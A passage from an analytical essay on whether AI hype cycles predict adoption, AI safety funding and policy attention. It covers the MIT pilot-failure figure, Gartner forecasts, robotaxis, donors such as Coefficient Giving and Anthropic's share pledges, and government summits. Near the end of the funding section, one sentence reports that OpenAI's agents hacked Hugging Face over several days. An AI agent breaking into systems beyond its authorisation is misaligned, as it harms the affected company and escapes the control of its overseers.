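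The sample was also tiny. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations. With three successes out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's correction is no more precise, since three successes in ten pilots would be compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%.

Challapally and colleagues also define success inconsistently. In one place they define it as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had noticed, and in another as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results. They measured returns six months after the pilot, when a company on a J-curve would still be losing money, and they acknowledge that six months may be too short.

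NANDA's researchers also had an interest in the result. They concluded that AI tools fail because the tools don't learn from feedback, and they recommended agent systems that do, including NANDA's own technology. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, mentioned this incentive but saw no sign that the researchers had skewed the results.

A high failure rate isn't unusual for new software. Goedecke, a software engineer, cites a similar 2016 study that found an 84% failure rate for large corporate IT projects. The definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but readers need a base rate like this before deciding that a 95% or 75% failure rate is bad news about AI in particular.

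The market's reaction to the MIT figure is better evidence about investors' mood than the figure is about AI. Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other AI-linked companies fell that week, which Kahn attributes partly to the figure and partly to Sam Altman's remark about a bubble in AI start-ups. In 2023 the consultancy Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots never reached full use, but Kahn says that earlier surveys of this kind had no effect on the stock market. If similar news moves shares only when investors are already nervous, their nervousness accounts for much of the movement. Still, investors had far more money at stake in 2025, so bad news could reasonably have mattered more to them.

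Since then, companies have kept adopting AI, but the share reporting a profit from it hasn't grown. The report's advice to buy AI tools rather than build them has also quickly become dated. Challapally and colleagues found that bought tools succeeded twice as often as those companies built themselves. But by mid-2026, 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools.

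### Gartner's cancellation forecast

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor risk control. It also reported a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a Gartner webinar, in which 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI and 42% said it had invested cautiously.

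That poll can't support the forecast, because it asked about investment, not cancellations, and people who attend a webinar on a subject are unlikely to be typical. Gartner published no calculation behind the 40% and didn't explain what counts as a project, or whether a company that replaces one agent with a better one has cancelled anything. The forecast is best read as the opinion of analysts who talk to many buyers. They may well be right, since S&P Global had found earlier that year that companies abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots, but that would mean agents were failing at about the usual rate.

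Gartner was also making optimistic forecasts. In its June release, it predicted that 33% of business applications would include agents by 2028. Two months later, in the same month as the GPT-5 launch and the MIT figure, Gartner (2025) predicted 40% by the end of 2026. The two forecasts are worded slightly differently, but the second is higher and earlier, so Gartner was becoming more optimistic about adoption while the press was at its gloomiest. These forecasts are compatible with the one about cancellations, because a company that starts ten agent projects and cancels four still has six more than before.

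The cancellation forecast has stayed in circulation longer than most of the evidence from that summer. Stringham repeated it in November 2026, and Gartner repeated it in October, still without any count of actual cancellations. Nobody can check whether it was right until the end of 2027, and perhaps not even then without better definitions.

In Gartner's October figures, only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, but more than 60% expected to do so within two years. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, that growth requires $r$ to be about 1.0. Adoption among the large companies in McKinsey's survey rose from 27% to 40% in a year, which gives an $r$ of about 0.6, and adoption among the smaller ones did not grow. McKinsey's measure is stricter, but unless agents start spreading much faster, many of the organisations in Gartner's figures will deploy them later than they expect.

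### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a long record of failed demonstrations from which people drew the wrong conclusion. In March 2004 DARPA, which had given up on its own driverless vehicle in 1987, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle drove just over seven miles. That year the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar desert course. By 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads, with someone at the wheel in case of trouble.

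Then the forecasts became far too optimistic, and later too pessimistic.

| Date | Prediction or verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford promises driverless cars for ride-hailing in 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in October 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft's president expects most Lyft rides to be in driverless cars within five years | Lyft sold its driverless-car unit in 2021 |
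| April 2019 | Elon Musk expects over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| October 2022 | A Bloomberg Businessweek headline says that driverless cars "are going nowhere" | Waymo was giving 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024 |

The optimists had seen cars handle ordinary traffic and assumed that the rest would follow quickly. But a taxi service also has to be safe in situations that a driver meets once in several years, and it takes an enormous amount of driving to show that it is. Suppose fatal accidents happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. American drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a fleet with no deaths is at least as safe, we need

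$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{3.0}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016, the same year Ford and Lyft made their promises. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

Accidents drove several companies out of the driverless-car business. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber gave up its driverless-car unit in 2020. In October 2023, a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

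Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, two years before the Bloomberg headline. People who dismissed the technology were therefore wrong to treat these withdrawals as evidence against all driverless cars. Waymo's competitors had left because they ran out of money, patience or public trust, which didn't affect how well Waymo's cars worked. When Argo closed, Ford's chief executive made the more careful claim that profitable driverless cars "at scale" were a long way off, and that has held up better. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), but Americans make roughly a billion trips a day, so Waymo's share is less than one in 10,000.

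California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). It was the second halt of the year, because Waymo's corrections after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem. The state found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Rides on city streets continued.

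Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Fortune reported. But that average can hide a weakness in a rare situation, such as a closed lane at night, and that weakness endangers road workers however safe the cars are elsewhere. The failed correction in May is a good reason to expect freeway service to return slowly, but a much weaker reason to lower a forecast for city streets, where Waymo gives most of its rides.

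## Whether safety funding follows the hype

Donors have greatly increased safety funding since 2022, including in the year after the GPT-5 launch. The clearest cutback by a major donor came in November 2022, just before ChatGPT set off the current boom, and it followed losses on cryptocurrency and Meta shares. So donations haven't simply risen and fallen with enthusiasm about AI. But much of the money that safety groups now hope for belongs to people who own shares in AI companies, which could tie the groups' budgets to the hype more closely than before.

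### What the totals count

The available totals for AI safety funding don't form a consistent series. The earliest come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar for AI Impacts. The post adds up the budgets of groups working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent AI, counting money in the year a group does the work. It leaves out near-term AI policy and mainstream research on software reliability, and its figures for companies are rough guesses.

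Most later totals count commitments, so a three-year grant appears in full in the year the donor approves it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports its own commitments to technical safety, security and training new people for the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for 13 donors, which the table adds up.

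| Year | Total | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by groups working on superintelligence risk |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | Same |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Public grants by the three largest long-standing funds |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments |
| 2025 | $351 million | Same |
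| 2025 | about $570 million | Manifund's list of donors |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | Coefficient Giving's commitments |
| 2026 | about $1.85 billion (expected) | Manifund's list of donors |

The totals for 2026 are the least certain, because many of the figures behind them are targets. For example, Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million. By November, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalising. Some money also appears twice, when one donor on the list gives to another.

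The definition of safety funding affects the total even more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors gave $9–15 billion to work on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, several times the $168 million in the table. The larger estimate must include many more donors or kinds of work.

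Recent growth in safety funding overstates the growth in safety work because some large grants cover several years. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together these grants add $138 million to the 2026 total but pay for only about $58 million of work a year.

None of these totals includes much government money. In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. That amount would have been more than all the private grants in the table for that year. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million that is partly funded by companies and donors, so adding government and private totals would count some of the money twice.

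Companies disclose the least about their safety spending. Multiplying the estimated size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture by a typical cost per employee gives about $32 million for 2023. But a few large experiments could cost more than the staff who run them. It's also hard to say what counts as safety work, since making a model follow instructions reduces some risks and also improves the product.

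By any of these definitions, safety funding is tiny compared with investment in AI. AI Impacts estimated that investors bought about $5 billion of shares in AI start-ups in 2016, roughly 760 times that year's safety spending. In 2024 corporate investment in AI was about 340 to 560 times the broader estimate of safety donations. Gartner's forecast of all AI spending in 2026 is about 1,360 times the expected total from Manifund's list. These ratios don't show a trend, because the first investment figure covers only start-ups and the last covers everything from chips to software subscriptions.

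### How a change of mood could reach a budget

Disillusionment with AI could reduce safety funding in at least four ways. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on how each kind of funder sets its budget.

| Channel | Likely effect of disillusionment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Fewer new donors and small gifts | Weeks to months |
| Donors' wealth | Fewer new grants if technology or AI shares fall | Months for applicants, years for existing grantees |
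| Government priorities | Smaller programmes, or different ones | One to three years |
| Companies' cash and computing power | Smaller safety teams, but perhaps more spare chips | Weeks to months |

Public concern probably has little effect on the largest donors, because most of them were funding AI safety long before ChatGPT. The July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's prominence hasn't yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. A slump in AI hype would therefore probably drive few donors away.

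The effect of a donor's wealth depends on how close the donor already is to spending as much as they can afford. Suppose a foundation earns a return of $r$ a year after inflation and wants to spend all its money in $n$ years, in equal yearly amounts. The share of its initial capital it can spend each year is

$$s = \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}.$$

A foundation that earns a 5% return can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year if it plans to use up its money over 20 years, or 5.5% if it plans to do so over 50. If the foundation's shares halve in value, the amount it can spend also halves. But a foundation that was spending only 3% of its capital can keep spending the same amount, because that is now 6%, which is still within the 20-year limit.

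A staff shortage can also hide a loss of wealth. A foundation that can afford to give $500 million a year, but has only enough staff to find and check $200 million of good grants, could lose half its money without cutting its grants. AI safety funders have been in a position close to this. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at what was then Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving too much, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. A hiring notice for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects for them.

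A boom can hurt safety research inside companies, because popular products need the same chips as safety experiments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. A slump in demand would leave a company with less cash but possibly more spare chips, so it could either help or hurt safety research.

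### How multi-year grants delay a cut

Suppose a safety fund normally receives $90 million a year and commits all of it to three-year grants, paid in equal parts. If $C(t)$ is what it commits in year $t$, the amount it pays out that year is

$$P(t)=\frac{C(t)+C(t-1)+C(t-2)}{3}.$$

Now suppose that donations halve for two years and then recover.

| Year | Donations and new commitments | Paid to grantees |
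|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $90 million | $90 million |
| 1 | $45 million | $75 million |
| 2 | $45 million | $60 million |
| 3 | $90 million | $60 million |
| 4 | $90 million | $75 million |
| 5 | $90 million | $90 million |

Donations fall by half, but payments never fall by more than a third. Grantees lose $90 million in total, the same as the fund, but over four years instead of two. Payments are still at their lowest in year 3, when donations have already recovered. An investigator who looked only at payments could easily blame the cut on an event that happened a year or two after the real cause.

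New applicants bear most of the early loss. In year 1, groups with existing grants receive the full amount promised, while first payments on new grants fall from $30 million to $15 million. A young researcher with a good idea may fail to get funding even in a year when the field's total spending looks healthy.

The smoothing works only if grants start in different years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded a large round of safety grants in 2015. AI Impacts assumes that researchers spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. This spread one year's funding over several, but many academic grants were due to end together in 2018. Farquhar warned that this might leave a "funding cliff".

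### FTX, Meta shares and ChatGPT

Changes in donors' wealth have had the clearest effect on safety funding so far, and most of those changes had nothing to do with AI. *Timeline of AI safety* records that rising cryptocurrency prices in 2017 led newly rich investors to donate to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety groups. In 2022, cryptocurrency money disappeared faster than it had arrived.

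Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched a charitable programme called the Future Fund in February 2022. By August it had promised roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. FTX went bankrupt on November 11, and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. In *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, Kahn (2022) described the anger and the scramble for answers among people in the charities he had supported. Some groups lost money they had been counting on, and others worried that the bankruptcy court would make them return what they had already received.

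Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI safety, pandemic preparedness and related work that month. It kept its existing commitments and continued to fund urgent needs, according to *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. Its main donors had also lost a lot of money when Meta shares fell, and its review of 2023 reported a 50% decline in assets, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. FTX's former grantees could apply to Open Philanthropy for help, but *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* warned that they would have to meet Open Philanthropy's usual standard, which was about to rise.

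To set the new standard, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's, and decided how far down the list it could afford to fund. It estimated that about 55% of its own grant money from that period would have met the new standard. Yet it expected its total giving in these areas to stay level or rise, because FTX's collapse had left so many good projects without a donor. It could afford this because it had been spending cautiously enough that, even after the losses, it could roughly double its spending before it was on course to run out of money within about 20 years.

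ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Over the next few months, public interest in AI rose sharply while the largest safety donor was deciding which kinds of project to stop funding. If safety funding simply followed the hype, that donor would have been expanding its funding instead.

The trend over the following two years is less clear. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* compiles the public grant records of several large donors. Their funding for work to protect the long-term future, mostly from AI and pandemics, fell by 13% after inflation between 2022 and 2024. But the donors' databases leave out some grants and add others late. One reader of the post suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of what it gave in this area in 2025. At one stage, that database listed only $28 million of technical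 safety grants for 2024.

Some of the weakness in funding was real, though. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI systems had made technical safety research more valuable, and that by 2025 it was "playing catch-up". So at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT, it was probably giving less to this research than the evidence warranted. The excitement may have made good grantmakers harder to hire, since AI companies wanted similar people, but this is a guess.

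Governments and companies responded to the boom more quickly. Britain announced its taskforce five months after ChatGPT's release. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, set up a safety research fund of just over $10 million. The timing suggests that the boom contributed to both, but GPT-4's release in March had also provided new evidence of what AI could do. Officials may have been reacting to that evidence, to the headlines or to both.

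The industry fund also shows why the end of a programme is weak evidence of disillusionment, since a fund of fixed size eventually runs out even if enthusiasm lasts. Manifund reports that the fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025, announced no grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and now appears to be closing.

### Giving after the GPT-5 launch

In September 2025, a month after the GPT-5 launch, Open Philanthropy recommended $28.7 million over three years for the safety research group FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. This was most of the at least $30 million in commitments that the group raised that year, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The grant is some evidence against the idea that disillusionment made large donors cut their giving, since they should then have approved fewer safety grants that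 autumn.

In October, Open Philanthropy asked other donors to join it in funding AI safety. It cited GPT-5 as evidence of danger because the model had reached the level that OpenAI itself rated "High" risk for biological and chemical misuse. Many journalists had just treated GPT-5 as evidence that AI was stalling.

Coefficient Giving's total giving across all causes rose by over 50% in 2025, and giving from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled to over $200 million, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its commitments to AI safety also more than doubled. It had probably decided on many of these grants before August 2025, so a delayed reaction would have appeared in 2026. Instead, it committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

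Coefficient Giving attributes the increase partly to shorter forecasts of when AI will transform the world. The head of its AI work cites rapid progress in capabilities, better coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI every day. Test results supported shortening the forecasts, as they did for the professional forecasters. Revenue and personal impressions depend more on mood than test results do, but revenue from paying customers is still better evidence than headlines.

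One fund did give less in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026, according to Manifund. Disillusionment with AI could explain the $6 million drop, but so could a single large grant moved from one year to the next. Giving rose in 2026 because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor and provided $29 million.

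The evidence rules out a large cut in safety funding after GPT-5, but not a small or brief one. It also mostly reflects one donor, Coefficient Giving, which provided about 72% of the 2025 total from Manifund's list. Changes in the total therefore depend largely on a few people there and on one couple's fortune. Their steady giving in 2025 doesn't show that a donor who started after ChatGPT would have been as steady.

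### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares could soon matter more to safety funding than any mood among existing donors. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, explains the three ways in which the shares could become donations:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. It hasn't said when the fund will start to give money away.
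- Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and Anthropic adds one or three shares for each one they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. Most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.
- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, but can change their minds. They may have to wait up to a year to sell.

TechCrunch estimated that these commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. At about 1.64 billion shares, each $1 change in the share price changes their value by $1.64 billion, almost as much as the 13 donors on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

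The shares fell to $87.64 by November 23, which reduced the value of the commitments to about $144 billion. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported, which would make the commitments worth nearly $198 billion. Most other AI shares had done badly that autumn. So much of safety donors' wealth depends on one company that it can move differently from the AI market as a whole.

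The value of the founders' pledge has been just as volatile, although they promised the same 80% throughout. In March 2026 the pledge was worth about $38 billion, based on Anthropic's value at the time, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offer price it was worth $112 billion.

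The Public Benefit Fund is even more sensitive to rising prices. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half of its starting level, which TechCrunch reported is $83 a share. At that price, the fund's shares are worth $70 billion. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the full 2%, the fund would hold about 1.19 billion shares and its value would more than double to $148 billion.

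Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If donors give away $144 billion evenly over ten years and 10% goes to safety, that is $1.4 billion a year, which would nearly double the expected total for 2026. A 1% share would be $144 million a year and increase it only slightly. Many employees are interested in global health and animal welfare, and some may prefer to fund political campaigns. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI's dangers and promise should make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones, but he says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

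The prospect of this money is already affecting budgets. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster partly so that safety groups will be large enough to use new donations well when they come. Groups need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now may be worth more than a dollar in two years. But growing early also exposes them to a fall in AI shares before they have received anything. A group that doubles its staff in 2026 because it expects gifts in 2028 will have to lay people off if the gifts don't arrive and its current donors can't make up the difference.

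A collapse in Anthropic's shares would still do less damage to grantees than FTX's collapse did. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and has written about the expected donations, told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. Charities would keep any money they had already received and turned into cash, but future grants would shrink.

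Some donors, including Tallinn, see an advantage in holding AI shares. If AI progresses quickly, the shares rise, and the donor has the most money when safety work is most urgent. This works well only if share prices follow capability, and in autumn 2026 most AI shares fell while the systems kept improving. If a donor cuts safety grants because investors have become pessimistic about AI's profits, safety funding is following investor sentiment, even if the donor's own view of the risk hasn't changed.

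An Anthropic windfall could make safety funding much larger overall while leaving some of the groups that check the company dependent on the same few donors as before. METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, told Transformer that it doesn't take donations from AI companies or their executives. Critics who want to stop AI development may not be offered any. Transformer has an interest in the subject, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

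Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This removes a personal conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit kept the shares, how much it can give still depends on the share price.

### Two views of what a bust would do

In August 2024, during an earlier period of investor doubt, Piper (2024) asked in a Vox newsletter what it would mean for AI safety if AI turned out to be "a bit of a bust". People pointed to delayed models, slow progress on commercial uses, high costs, and free competing models that made it hard to charge much. Piper thought many of them didn't have the full picture, and that some had always insisted the technology was worthless. Her larger point was that the big safety challenges remain however AI companies fare financially, since whether today's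 companies make money doesn't settle whether someone will eventually build AI that people can't control.

Piper is right that the two are separate, but they aren't completely independent. A severe bust would leave companies with less money for chips and research, which would probably delay the most dangerous systems. Some safety work would then be less urgent, and a donor could reasonably spend more slowly. That wouldn't necessarily be a reason to spend less in total, because research that takes ten years would be more useful if there were more likely to be time to finish it.

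Donors who agree with Piper might still give less in a bust, but nothing has tested this yet. Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled in the year after she wrote, but AI companies' revenue also grew quickly, so there was no commercial bust. The autumn 2026 share falls are too recent for grant data to show any effect. Manifund last updated its list on November 1, four days before the Nasdaq's worst day, and most donors won't publish their 2027 grants for a year or more.

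Other critics think the hype itself is the danger. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, argues that the most pressing crisis is that people overestimate AI's abilities and effects, which has inflated an enormous speculative bubble. Scherer complains that even policymakers who criticise AI accept that it will transform society. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, draw on earlier technology booms to warn about the harm this one is doing. If such critics are right about AI's abilities, hype encourages donors to fund protection against speculative disasters and neglect people AI is already hurting, such as workers who lose their jobs or loan applicants rejected by faulty algorithms.

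Showing that safety funding takes money from work on present harms would require counting spending on both in the same way over several years. Existing totals can't show this, because most deliberately leave out work on fairness, privacy and jobs. It is at least as likely that the money would otherwise have gone to other causes. Coefficient Giving's main alternatives include malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and Jacco suggested that the growth in its AI grants was either new money or money taken from causes outside long-term risk.

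The boom has also brought money to work on present harms. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, as much as Longview Philanthropy, one of the largest safety donors, had hoped to direct to AI safety in 2026. But a company may prefer to fund research on some present harms over others, and research on jobs is less awkward for Anthropic than research on whether it should be building its models.

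Some risks that were speculative in 2024 have also since become present ones. Redwood Research recently helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Donors who fund research on agents that escape human control are now partly funding work on something that has happened. That doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it gives donors a reason to fund the research even if AI shares fall.

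## Whether policy attention rises and falls with the hype

Policy attention to AI safety has not always risen and fallen with the hype. The US government turned away from AI safety during a boom, and California passed its main AI safety law in the gloom after GPT-5. We might expect policy to follow the public mood more closely than safety funding does, because a donor who stays worried about AI after everyone else has lost interest can keep giving money, while a legislator can do very little without votes from colleagues.

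### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, describes how Americans become alarmed about a social problem and then lose interest before anyone has solved it. Downs, an economist, called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. *Pre-problem.* The problem exists and worries some experts, but the public hasn't noticed it.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* A dramatic event alarms people, and politicians promise a quick solution.
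3. *Realising the cost.* People learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the problem.
4. *Decline of interest.* Some people get discouraged, some would rather not think about it, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually in its second stage.
5. *Post-problem.* The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that began during the alarm usually survive.

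Gartner's cycle describes hopes for a technology, which fall because products disappoint, while Downs's describes worry over a problem, which fades because solutions are expensive, even if the problem is as bad as ever. Downs also predicts that attention won't really recover, though it will stay higher than it was before the alarm.

Downs expected the cycle mainly in problems that hurt a minority, benefit a majority or a powerful group, and are no longer exciting. AI's dangers meet the first two conditions so far, since AI has seriously harmed few people and its makers and customers gain from rapid development. Whether they meet the third depends on events. Downs noted that interest in the causes of America's city riots fell sharply once the riots were no longer on television every night. A series of AI accidents could hold people's attention for as long as it continued.

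Downs relied on impressions, so Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in data. They recorded the 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and mid-1982. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak of public concern. In the five areas they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before.

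Welfare fits the pattern well. The government made about one change a year before the 1960s, 3.5 a year during that decade and two a year afterwards. Peters and Hogwood list transport among the five, but it is less convincing because, if we allow for the different lengths of the periods, the rate fell from 2.2 changes a year before the peak to 1.8 after it. They also admit that reorganising an agency can leave its policies unchanged. Still, the study supports Downs's claim that a burst of attention can leave lasting institutions behind.

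### Polls, speeches and laws

Americans' concern about AI rose in 2023 and stayed near that level through June 2025. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. It jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and barely moved after reports in late 2024 that scaling was yielding diminishing returns. But hardly anyone named technology as the country's biggest problem.

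Legislators' interest kept growing after the public's levelled off. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries rose by 21% in 2024, to nine times their 2016 level. American states passed 49 laws on AI in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Peters and Hogwood's results would suggest a delay like this, since laws take time to write.

These counts are of limited use here because they cover AI in general. A speech that welcomes a new data centre counts as much as one about extinction, and many of the state laws were about deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). Annual figures would also miss a dip that lasted a few weeks. A proper test would compare weekly counts of speeches on AI risk before and after launches, accidents and elections. Without such a test, we can only compare the main changes in policy with what else was happening at the time.

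### From Bletchley to Paris

The first surge of policy attention came in 2023. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. An open letter called for a six-month pause in the most advanced research, and hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Obsolete attributes this mainly to a feeling that AI was further along and moving faster than almost anyone had expected.

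Governments acted within months of GPT-4's release in March 2023. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up safety institutes. GPT-4 brought both excitement and real evidence of progress, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered more.

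The Paris summit of February 2025 is more informative. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Britain complained that the statement said too little about national security, and a few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By August, Transformer had pointed readers to an article on how liberal democracies had retreated from AI safety in international talks.

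AI hype was strong at the time of the Paris summit. OpenAI had announced o3's record scores two months earlier and, in January, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just drawn worldwide attention with a cheap reasoning model. If hype makes governments worry about safety, we would expect them to have worried more in Paris than at Bletchley.

The American election better explains most of the change. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, three weeks before the summit. DeepSeek's success also made officials more afraid of falling behind China, so the drawbacks of strict rules seemed greater. That resembles Downs's third stage. As Downs would have predicted, the British and American institutes survived, although both dropped "safety" from their names.

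### Washington after GPT-5

Two days after the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The economist Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the whole statement. Sacks said people worried about AI had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and become godlike. Instead, he wrote, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability and different strengths. He added that open models offered most of the performance for a fraction of the cost, and that people still had to set the models' goals and check their work. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation and said predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

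Sacks praised the strong improvement in the models and allowed that the race could change. He did not claim that progress had stopped. Cowen, who agreed with him, was "quite pleased with GPT-5". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took the main point to be that a single dominant model now looked far-fetched. That was a reasonable inference about who would control AI, but it gave little reason to think that any company could control the models it built. Five companies can each build a model that escapes their control, and close competition gives them a reason to rush their safety tests.

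Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". GPT-5's results were on the existing trend, so they could not have proved the idea wrong.

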